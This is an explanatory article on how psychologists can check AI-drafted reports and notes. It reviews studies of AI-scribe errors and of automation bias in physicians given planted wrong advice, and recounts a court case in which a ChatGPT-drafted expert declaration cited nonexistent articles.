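The study is a poor guide to the reports psychologists sign in 2026. Lockwood's team used GPT-4 as it was in November 2023, and no clinician corrected its drafts. The psychologists also rated the drafts' quality rather than their accuracy, and a well-written summary can still report the wrong test score.

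Psychologists seem to use AI for parts of a report. *AI in Psychoeducational Assessment*, another 2025 preprint, covers 100 school psychologists who used AI at work, 45 of them for report writing. Of those 45, 69% had it rewrite sections for clarity and 67% had it generate recommendations, but none relied on it for an entire report. Nearly all (94%) edited the text before using it, though editing does not necessarily include checking the claims. According to NovoPsych, which would have every reason to cite a favourable comparison, nobody has yet published one between clinician-reviewed AI reports and reports that psychologists wrote unaided.

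### What research can tell her about one child

Suppose a psychologist assesses a nine-year-old boy who rarely finishes his schoolwork. The model's draft contains the sentence "His slow processing speed, which is common in ADHD, explains why he does not finish his work." (The boy, his scores and the draft are invented.) Research can confirm only that slow processing speed is common in ADHD, because researchers have compared groups of children with and without ADHD but have not studied this boy.

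Even a well-established difference between groups may reveal little about one member. Imagine a test on which children with ADHD average 93 and other children average 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 in both groups. About a third of the children with ADHD would still score above the other group's average. If the scores follow the normal bell curve, a score of 79 is only about 1.7 times as likely from a child with ADHD as from another child. A psychologist who considered the diagnosis as likely as not before the test should now put it at about 63%. The sentence "his score shows that he has ADHD" would therefore greatly overstate the evidence, even if the draft cited an excellent study to support it.

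Research on groups helps her with the boy by showing which explanations are common at his age, how precisely a test measures, and which treatments have helped similar children. But to find out what is true of him, she needs his scores, his history, and what she and the adults around him have seen him do.

### Sorting the statements in a draft

Before checking anything, the psychologist can sort the draft's statements by what could confirm them.

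| Statement | Example | Check it against | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from the record | "He repeated first grade." | School records, referral letter, interview notes | A detail nobody mentioned |
| Test result | "His Working Memory score of 79 is borderline." | Scoring sheet and test manual | A label from an older edition |
| Diagnostic claim | "He has six symptoms of inattention and so meets the criteria for ADHD." | Every criterion in the named manual | A symptom count that ignores the other criteria |
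| Inference | "He avoids reading because he fears failure." | All the evidence for and against it | An explanation that reads like a finding |

The label "borderline" comes from the previous edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. The current edition, the WISC-V, calls scores from 70 to 79 "very low".

The diagnostic claim is missing more evidence. Six symptoms of inattention meet the DSM-5-TR's count for a child, but they must have lasted at least six months and interfere with his life. Several must have been present before the age of 12, and several must appear in at least two settings. The psychologist also has to rule out other disorders that would explain them better. If all six come from a questionnaire his mother filled in, somebody still has to ask his teacher about them before the claim can be verified.

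Many sentences combine several kinds of statement. The sentence about processing speed contains a test result, a finding about groups and an inference about cause, so the psychologist has to separate them, as she would separate the claims in a paragraph with a single citation.

Inferences are the hardest claims to check, because even experts who agree with one may be wrong. In *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, a 2025 pilot study, seven psychiatrists compared GPT-4's interpretations of ten people with their own. On all five topics, which included defence mechanisms and the influence of parents, their median answer was that GPT-4's interpretation was at a similar level to theirs. GPT-4 can evidently write interpretations like a psychiatrist's. But this similarity doesn't show that either interpretation is true of the person, because there is no established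 set of correct answers about someone's defence mechanisms to check them against.

### Checking the test scores

Test scores are much easier to check, and an error in one can spread through the whole report. Gabriel Cline, a psychologist on Missouri's licensing board, found that an AI system repeatedly produced incorrect test results. He noticed the errors because he knew the field, and thinks he might otherwise have accepted them. He describes this in *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, an article from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, which represents licensing boards in the United States and Canada.

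A psychologist can check the scores in a draft in five steps.

1. She confirms the child's date of birth, the test date and the edition of the test, because the norms depend on all three.
2. She compares every number in the draft with the scoring sheet, including the name of the scale it belongs to.
3. She looks up the percentile and the verbal label in the manual.
4. Where the draft compares two scores, she checks whether measurement error alone could explain the gap.
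5. She looks up how common a gap of that size is among children in general.

The sentence about the boy fails at the second step. His scoring sheet lists Processing Speed as 94 and Working Memory as 79, on scales with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 34% of children score below 94, so his processing speed is average. Only about 8% score below 79, so if either score needs explaining, it is the one for working memory.

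She then has to find out whether the 15-point gap is real, since no test measures perfectly. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects true differences between children, with the rest being error. Assume a reliability of 0.90 for Working Memory and 0.88 for Processing Speed. The standard error of a single score is 15 × √(1 − reliability), which gives 4.7 and 5.2 points. To combine them, she adds their squares and takes the square root, which simplifies to

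standard error of the difference = 15 × √(2 − 0.90 − 0.88) ≈ 7.0

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 13.8 points. If the boy's working memory and processing speed were equally good, measurement error would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. His gap is 15 points, so his working memory probably is weaker.

That threshold is right only if she had a reason to compare these two scores before she saw them. The WISC-V has five main index scores, which make ten possible pairs, and a model that picks out the widest gap is more likely to pick a chance result. With a strict correction for ten comparisons and similar reliabilities, the threshold would be about 20 points, and the boy's 15-point gap would not meet it.

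A real gap can also be common. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 (another assumption; the actual figures are in the manual), the gap between them has a standard deviation of 15 points. About one child in six would then score at least 15 points lower on Working Memory than on Processing Speed, and most of those children presumably finish their schoolwork.

The psychologist could now correct the draft to read "His weak working memory explains why he does not finish his work." That sentence would name the right index, but its claim about cause would still be an inference. The boy might instead leave work unfinished because he sleeps badly, worries about making mistakes or has trouble reading. She can ask his teacher whether he finishes when he gets one instruction at a time, and give him a different memory test on another day. If both results support the explanation, she has decent grounds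 for it but should still present it as her interpretation.

### When AI also wrote the record

Checking a draft against the record works only if the record is accurate, and a language model may have written part of the record too. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record and transcribe sessions and then draft the notes.

In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) staged six admission interviews in German at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with nurses, doctors and volunteers playing the patients. After each interview, the interviewer wrote a report, and software based on GPT-4 produced another. Raters then compared both reports with the audio recording on 209 items, such as whether the patient drank alcohol or had visual hallucinations.

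The human reports were right on 94% of the items and the AI reports on 78%. On average, an AI report left out 33.5 items that were in the recording, compared with 6.3 for a human one. It also contained 13.2 items that the recording didn't support, compared with 7.0. The difference in unsupported items wasn't statistically significant, but with six interviews, only a very large difference would have been significant.

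The software recorded family history perfectly but got only 74% of mental state items right, compared with 96% for the interviewers. In one interview, the doctor recorded passive death wishes but no suicidal thoughts or plans, while the AI report listed suicidality as present and added hallucinations. The software also listed sleep problems as the reason for the same patient's antidepressant, which his psychiatrist had prescribed for depression. The patient had said only that he was sleeping a little better. A later reader could conclude that nobody had treated his depression.

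Another patient said that her relationship had ended five or six months earlier, around the start of her depressive episode. The software transcribed "months" as "years", and the report repeated the error. Comparing the report with the transcript would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in both. The psychologist would have had to check the recording or ask the patient. An interviewer's memory can also be wrong. One interviewer wrote that a patient had recalled all three words in a memory test, but the patient had not, and the AI report was correct.

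Newer scribes may be better. NovoPsych cites a 2026 comparison by Foo and colleagues, in which three general practitioners rated notes from simulated consultations without knowing whether a human or an AI scribe had written them. The notes from four commercial scribes scored higher than the human ones for accuracy and freedom from invented content. This result and the Berlin team's can both be right, because a GP consultation probably contains more plain facts and fewer judgements about state of mind than a psychiatric admission does, and because the GPs gave ratings while the Berlin team counted errors item by item.

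The largest count of invented content comes from general medicine. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes and found that 1.47% had no basis in the original data. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. At that rate of invention, a 50-sentence report would contain an average of 0.7 invented sentences. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed.

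Some errors are harder to recognise because they sound professional. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just tried an AI scribe with actors playing patients. One had asked a patient, "Could you hear any voices?", and was pleased that the note read "denied auditory hallucinations". Bokhari and colleagues are warier, because the phrase implies that the clinician specifically assessed the symptom, and a scribe could write it when nobody had asked. The scribe's template also marked topics the psychiatrists had skipped, such as criminal history, as "not assessed", which is far more useful to the next reader than a denial of a symptom nobody asked about.

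Another of the eight found a patient's mood recorded as "euphoric" when it wasn't. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, points out that scribes work from sound alone and can't capture body language or visible distress. The psychologist should therefore write her own description of the patient's appearance, facial expression and movement.

### What reviewing a note involves

Most clinics that use scribes rely on the clinician to catch such errors. The largest study of this arrangement in mental health is *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul et al., 2026), whose authors all work for the online therapy company Talkspace. It reports that the company's therapists submitted more than 286,000 AI-drafted session notes in about a year. Therapists had to review each draft, and the system wouldn't accept a note until they had made at least one edit. They rated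 6.5% of the notes, and about 98% of those ratings were positive.

The submitted notes were on average 93% similar to the drafts. McCrudden and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafts needed little editing. That may be true, but the similarity would be just as high if therapists hardly read the drafts. The study didn't compare the notes with what patients had said, so it can't show which explanation is right.

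Similarity is also a poor measure of whether an edit mattered. If someone deletes the word "no" from "no suicidal thoughts" in a 200-word note, the two versions still share more than 99% of their words. A therapist can also satisfy a rule that requires one edit by changing a word that makes no difference.

Cooper and colleagues, in the psychotherapy work group's report, advise psychologists to analyze AI text critically rather than treat it as a draft that needs only light editing. For a session note, the psychologist could jot down her own view of the patient's risk, mood and medication before she opens the AI draft, then compare the two the same day, while she still remembers the session. If they differ on risk, she should go back to the recording, if she still has it, or to the patient.

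### What the signer answers for

Professional bodies agree that the psychologist who signs a report is responsible for all of it. The American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI in 2025. According to *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice* (Talbot, 2025), a summary on a software vendor's site, the guidance's demands include openness with clients, safeguards against bias, data privacy, validation of tools and human oversight. Cooper and colleagues interpret the guidance to mean that a more sophisticated tool doesn't reduce the need for oversight. They add that the association still has no formal guidelines for AI use.

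The association's Ethics Code is older than chatbots but has more force, because psychologists can face discipline for breaching it. It holds them responsible for interpreting tests properly, even when they use an automated scoring service, and requires them to base their opinions on sufficient information. *Ethical Considerations in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, an article in the newsletter of the American Board of Professional Psychology, which certifies specialists, applies the Code's standards on competence and avoiding harm to AI and concludes that psychologists who use AI must verify what it generates.

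The work group's non-binding report recommends reasoning independently first, verifying what the model produces, protecting confidentiality, and reviewing AI-assisted documents before they enter a record. Removing the boy's name may not protect his confidentiality because, as Cooper and colleagues note, the details that make a case worth analysing often identify the person.

Licensing boards can take away a psychologist's right to practise, but they have offered less guidance so far. Alex Siegel, a lawyer and psychologist who is ASPPB's director of professional affairs, says many boards have told him they lack the knowledge to write rules on AI and would prefer another agency to do it. He expects that practitioners may have to answer for their use of AI even when another company supplied the technology. He adds that some states hold the clinician responsible and protect the platform. Cline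 would tell patients at intake which tool he plans to use and what for, and would not use it on anyone who refused. These are personal views in an ASPPB article, and no board has to follow them.

In the same article, Ian Nicholson, a former president of the regulator in Ontario, Canada, likewise speaking for himself, also says that checking is the psychologist's duty. He expects regulators to rely on broad professional standards, because the technology will have changed before they finish writing detailed rules. In its practice guidelines, the Australian Psychological Society, a professional body rather than the regulator, holds psychologists fully responsible for anything their technology generates. It also rules out using AI in place of clinical judgement or formulation, the psychologist's explanation of how a patient's problems arose. Under that rule, a model may help word the sentence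 about the boy's working memory, but the psychologist has to work out the explanation herself.

Cline compares AI to a capable intern whose work needs review, and Nicholson compares it to a junior member of staff. These comparisons are useful but limited, because an intern who was present for a memory test can tell the supervisor how the patient behaved when it got difficult. If she asks a model why it wrote "slow processing speed", it will generate a new explanation, which may be unrelated to how it produced the phrase. She needs the scoring sheet and her own notes to check whether the phrase is justified.

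Siegel advises psychologists to document how they choose and use an AI product. For the boy's report, the psychologist could keep the model's draft with the corrected index marked, the scoring sheet, and a brief note of what the teacher said. If his parents or his school question the report two years later, she can show what she checked and which explanation was hers.

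## How wrong advice affects trained physicians

All of these checks depend on the checker's judgement, which a wrong answer can sway before she starts checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes two forms. Clinicians may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or they may fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. The review has to rely on a trial with physicians because researchers have mostly tested physicians rather than other clinicians.

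### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the most direct test, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the team planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

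Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with wrong advice would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

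Both groups had the same training, cases and access to ChatGPT, so the comparison isolates the effect of getting wrong advice instead of right advice. It can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none, because there was no group without AI. The results are consistent with an unaided score of 75%, in which case the right advice raised scores by ten points and the flawed advice lowered them by less than two. They are also consistent with an unaided score of 85%, in which case the right advice had no effect and the flawed advice accounts for the whole difference between the groups.

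The trial also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial therefore shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not that the training was useless.

Experience seems to protect physicians somewhat against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. A psychologist who uses a good model will often see a similar run of correct answers before the first serious error.

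### Errors physicians would have made anyway

A physician can make the same mistake as the AI without copying it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed its suggestions on the screen in 140 of the consultations and generated suggestions that the physician didn't see in the other 120.

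When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the physician still gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the same misleading symptoms led both to the same error. The 29 matches therefore shouldn't all be attributed to the AI, since many of those physicians would probably have gone wrong without it.

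The difference wasn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.09). The adjusted difference was 17 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point reduction in matching errors to a 37-point increase. The study is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, and the lack of significance doesn't make it evidence against automation bias.

The assistant helped overall. The share of consultations in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. But the physicians without AI couldn't look anything up, which favored the assistant in the comparison. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

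Most of the benefit came from the hardest cases. On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 points better without the assistant. This pattern is less certain than it looks, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if the physicians without AI did badly on it. If a few of those physicians were just unlucky, the case counts as hard and the assistant looks helpful by comparison.

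*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which also used unaided clinicians for comparison, reports a clearer effect. Among clinicians who saw an AI's recommended treatment, 26.8% of choices were plans the AI had mentioned, compared with 8.0% among those who hadn't seen it. The shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

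### A colleague can mislead too

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect. They argue that physicians should match their scrutiny to the AI's accuracy relative to their own, rather than doubt everything it produces equally.

An experiment by Gaube et al. supports the point about colleagues. People wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in that experiment, wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. The comparison with colleagues has limits, though, because a physician who has worked with someone for years knows which of their opinions to question, and has no such history with a model that replaced an earlier one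 last month.

Some evidence also suggests that physicians perform worse when they ignore AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This may be because the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

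### What too much doubt costs

A simple formula shows how accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice trade off. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *w* the share of its right advice that the physician rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong advice that she corrects. If she ends up wrong whenever she rejects right advice, then

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers cases where the AI was right and she accepted its answer, and the second covers cases where it was wrong and she found the right answer anyway.

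Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A trusting physician who rejects 5% of its right advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice gets 76 + 8 = 84 cases right, four more than the AI alone. A wary physician who corrects 60% of the wrong advice but rejects 20% of the right advice gets 64 + 12 = 76 cases right, four fewer than if she had accepted all of it.

| Physician | *w* | *c* | Joint accuracy, *a* = 0.8 | Joint accuracy, *a* = 0.5 |
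|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.675 |
| Wary | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Selective | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.775 |

When the AI is right only half the time, the wary physician does better than the trusting one. The two do equally well when it is right in about 57% of cases. The planted errors in Qazi's trial made the advice wrong in half of the cases, so general suspicion would have helped far more than it would with a better AI. The trial therefore doesn't show that physicians should be equally suspicious of every answer. The selective physician does best in both columns because she doubts the AI when it is wrong, but that is much harder than raising or lowering her suspicion of every answer.

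The formula also weights all mistakes equally. With the 80% AI, the trusting physician rejects 4 right answers and follows 12 wrong ones, while the wary physician rejects 16 and follows 8. If following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the wary physician does less harm overall. False reassurance about suicide risk could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary extra assessment, but the difference is probably smaller when the advice is about which of two similar questionnaires to use.

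### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Measured values for *w* and *c* come from a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer that a retrieval system called CORA chose and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice, and could then change their own answer.

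The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians' final answer was wrong in 10.4% of those and right in 33.7% of the decisions where CORA was wrong. With these values, the formula gives the observed 82.6%. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer from CORA, because they gave a wrong final answer 67 times when it was right and a right one only 31 times when it was wrong.

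That doesn't justify accepting every answer in a clinic. The team used only exam-style questions for which the system rated the material it had found as sufficient. Those questions came with four answer options, which physicians don't have when they see real patients.

The citations strongly affected whether physicians changed their answers, both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

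These physicians had carried out the third check by reading the passages and judging whether they supported the answer. They judged wrongly and gave up a correct answer as a result. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer. Comparing the passage with the claim point by point should make this mistake less likely.

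The figures for wrong advice come from just 48 decisions, and the team didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Some physicians may have been persuaded by CORA's answer first and then rated its passages generously.

### Cues about how accurate the advice is

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make physicians more selective. In this second trial, 72 physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice each physician received contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the DecenTrialz registry entry, participants needed at least 10 hours of training in using a language model.

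Half of the physicians saw only the advice, and the others also saw two cues. The first was a general cue showing ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard test for models. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for the advice on each case, shown with a traffic light in the matching colour. The team calculated this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

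The physicians with cues scored 7.6 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the score covered both right and wrong advice, the gain already accounts for any good advice that the cues led physicians to reject. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the case rating probably produced most of the gain, because a benchmark score would have been a poor guide to advice that the team had deliberately made wrong half the time.

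The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. People planted these errors in advice from a capable model, so other capable models had a good chance of detecting them. But the light could have been green if all three models had picked up the same hoax, such as bixonimania.

Lower trust in wrong advice doesn't always stop people from following it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A psychologist can make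 corrections a little easier by keeping the manual and the guideline open while she reads the answer.

### Does it help to reason first?

The advice from Cooper and colleagues to reason independently first sounds obviously right, but trials with physicians provide surprisingly little support for it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (preprint 2025; *npj Digital Medicine* 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared using AI before and after physicians made their own assessment. Seventy US physicians worked on up to six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others first wrote down their answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the system along with the case.

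| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |

The difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a 3-point difference. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did score a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

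One reason may be that the model copied from the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even when it was instructed to ignore that answer. A psychologist who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her own view first but keep it out of the prompt.

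Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, also found similar accuracy whether physicians saw the AI's suggestions from the start or only after making their own diagnosis. Five junior endocrinologists diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone before seeing the suggestions, and six other physicians had them from the start. The top diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second. The first group's final diagnoses were more closely correlated with the AI's in whether they were right (0.72 to 0.88, against 0.29 to 0.75), so reasoning first didn't make physicians more independent. But the groups were different people, three of the six physicians in the second group were residents, and Huang and colleagues describe no random assignment, so the order may not explain the difference.

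Neither study deliberately included errors, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning first protects against wrong advice. Chanda's physicians did receive wrong advice after committing to an answer, and they gave up a correct one in 17 of 48 such decisions. Reasoning first evidently doesn't fully protect people, though they might have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

The best support for the advice comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a rationale for a classroom scenario. As the title indicates, those who judged first were less likely to follow a misleading recommendation. This question needs a trial with clinicians that varies both whether they judge before seeing the AI's advice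 and whether that advice is correct, but none seems to have been done.

Until someone runs it, reasoning first is still a sensible habit for the psychologist, mainly because it leaves her with a record. If she wrote down that a patient's nightmares predate the crash and no longer thinks so after reading the model's answer, she can see that she changed her mind and ask why. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, which similarly recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation on grounds other than its source, and that they record those grounds.

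### What this means for psychologists

No published trial appears to have given psychologists planted errors from a language model and measured their decisions. The closest is *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians diagnosed autism with and without an AI support system. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it didn't. The paper also reports that they were significantly more confident with the system on, but the *P* value of 0.058 just misses the usual threshold. As in Qazi's trial, the accuracy figures compare right advice with wrong advice.

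In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated the quality of advice but didn't have to act on it. They couldn't tell which advice an AI had written, and about 94% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. Psychologists might therefore be more sceptical than physicians of advice they know comes from a machine, or they might rate it sceptically and follow it anyway, as the nurses did.

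Wrong advice can probably mislead psychologists too, since it has misled radiologists, general physicians and trainee teachers. But the 14 points from Qazi's trial can't be applied to psychologists, because they depend on the physicians, the six cases, the time limit and how convincing the planted errors were. The best order of consultation isn't settled even for physicians, so it can't be applied to psychologists either.

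The physicians in these studies also worked on cases with a correct diagnosis on file, so researchers could measure how often they rejected right advice or followed wrong advice. A psychological formulation usually has no such answer. A psychologist who abandons a good explanation because of a model's output may never find out, and she cannot estimate her own *w* and *c*. She can come closer to an estimate by using questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a patient meets the criteria for PTSD. If she records her own conclusion, the model's output and the result of a later structured interview for twenty or thirty patients, she will have at least a rough idea of whether she trusts the model too much or too little.

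## False citations in an expert's court declaration

A psychologist who accepts a model's mistake in her own practice may never find out, but if the mistake is in a report for a court, the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look for it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, they found one within two weeks, and the judge then refused to consider any of the expert's testimony.

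Minnesota restricts "deepfakes", fake recordings or images realistic enough to pass as real, when someone spreads them to influence an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, arguing that it violated their freedom of speech. On 1 November 2024 the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed declarations, which are written statements signed under penalty of perjury, from two experts. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation and who charged $600 an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024).

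Judge Laura Provinzino's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 10 January 2025) lists three errors in his declaration. Two of the academic articles he cited did not exist, and a third was cited with the wrong authors. *Judge scolds state over AI errors in 'deepfakes' lawsuit* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2025) gives the full title of one invented article, which began "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". The declaration argued that deepfake videos create "a stronger illusion of authenticity" than text, and a title that repeats a claim this closely is a small reason for suspicion.

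### How the references got in

Hancock explained the errors in a second declaration, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. He had searched the literature with Google Scholar and GPT-4o and outlined his points in Word. For each of two paragraphs, he pasted his points into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph. Each set of points ended with "[cite]", his reminder to add a reference later. GPT-4o apparently treated the reminder as an instruction and replaced it with an invented reference. Hancock then pasted the result into his first declaration.

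By his own account, he then edited the text extensively for substance, confirming that the paragraphs said what he believed. He didn't check whether the two references existed, and with the reminders gone he forgot to add the real ones. He normally validates citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he skipped that step here. Provinzino found this particularly troubling because she expected more care with a sworn statement than with an article.

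Hancock's reminder was a poor safeguard because the model could delete it. A safer check starts from the finished reference list and requires a saved copy of every work on it. The two invented articles would have failed this check, however well they fitted the text, because there were no copies to save.

Hancock reconstructed his explanation because he couldn't remember exactly what he had typed. The opposing lawyers noted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024) that ChatGPT logs past sessions, and they asked him to preserve his log. Provinzino called the explanation plausible. Techdirt's writer, who knows and likes Hancock, believed it but thought the mistake unacceptable in a court filing.

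The lawyers also attacked one of the replacement references, a 2021 article that Hancock had co-written. He offered it as support for his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. The lawyers quoted its statement that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock relied on a different passage, which he summarised as showing that misleading audiovisual information "may be more likely to be trusted than verbal messages". Both readings could be right, because detecting a lie and trusting a message are different outcomes. But even his summary supports only "may be", whereas the declaration had "are". The lawyers were arguing for their clients, and Provinzino didn't rule on this point. If the lawyers were right, the replacement passed the first two checks but failed the third.

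### Why the judge refused a corrected version

Ellison asked on 27 November to file a corrected declaration. His opponents objected that it was 26 days late and changed the substance, but Provinzino denied the request on other grounds. She held that Hancock's citing of false references "shatters his credibility with this Court", so she would not consider his testimony in any version when deciding whether to block the law temporarily. She therefore denied the request as moot. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024), the state had already said it wouldn't object to the original being excluded if she refused the corrected version.

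Provinzino accepted that Hancock was qualified, that he had made an honest mistake, and that his claims might be accurate, but she still excluded his testimony. A psychologist who finds an invented reference in her own notes can replace it and keep the claim. A judge usually can't assess the research herself, so she has to rely on the witness, and the references are part of her evidence that the witness is reliable. The ruling didn't settle whether deepfakes are more persuasive than text.

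This may seem harsh, because the state lost a whole declaration, including the paragraphs with sound sources, over two false references. The best argument for it is that if experts could always replace false references after the other side found them, they would have less reason to check before signing, and their opponents would pay for the checking. Provinzino did mention the time and money that the other party spends dealing with false sources. The state also lost less than it might have, because she admitted the declaration of its other expert, Jevin West, which covered much of the same background. Exclusion would be harder to defend if the witness were the only psychologist who had examined a child.

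The ruling has limits as a precedent. Judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly at this early stage, so Provinzino did not do the full reliability review that federal courts use for expert testimony at trial. The exclusion also made little difference to the outcome. Provinzino refused to block the law because Franson had waited more than sixteen months to ask, and the federal appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, does not discuss Hancock's exclusion.

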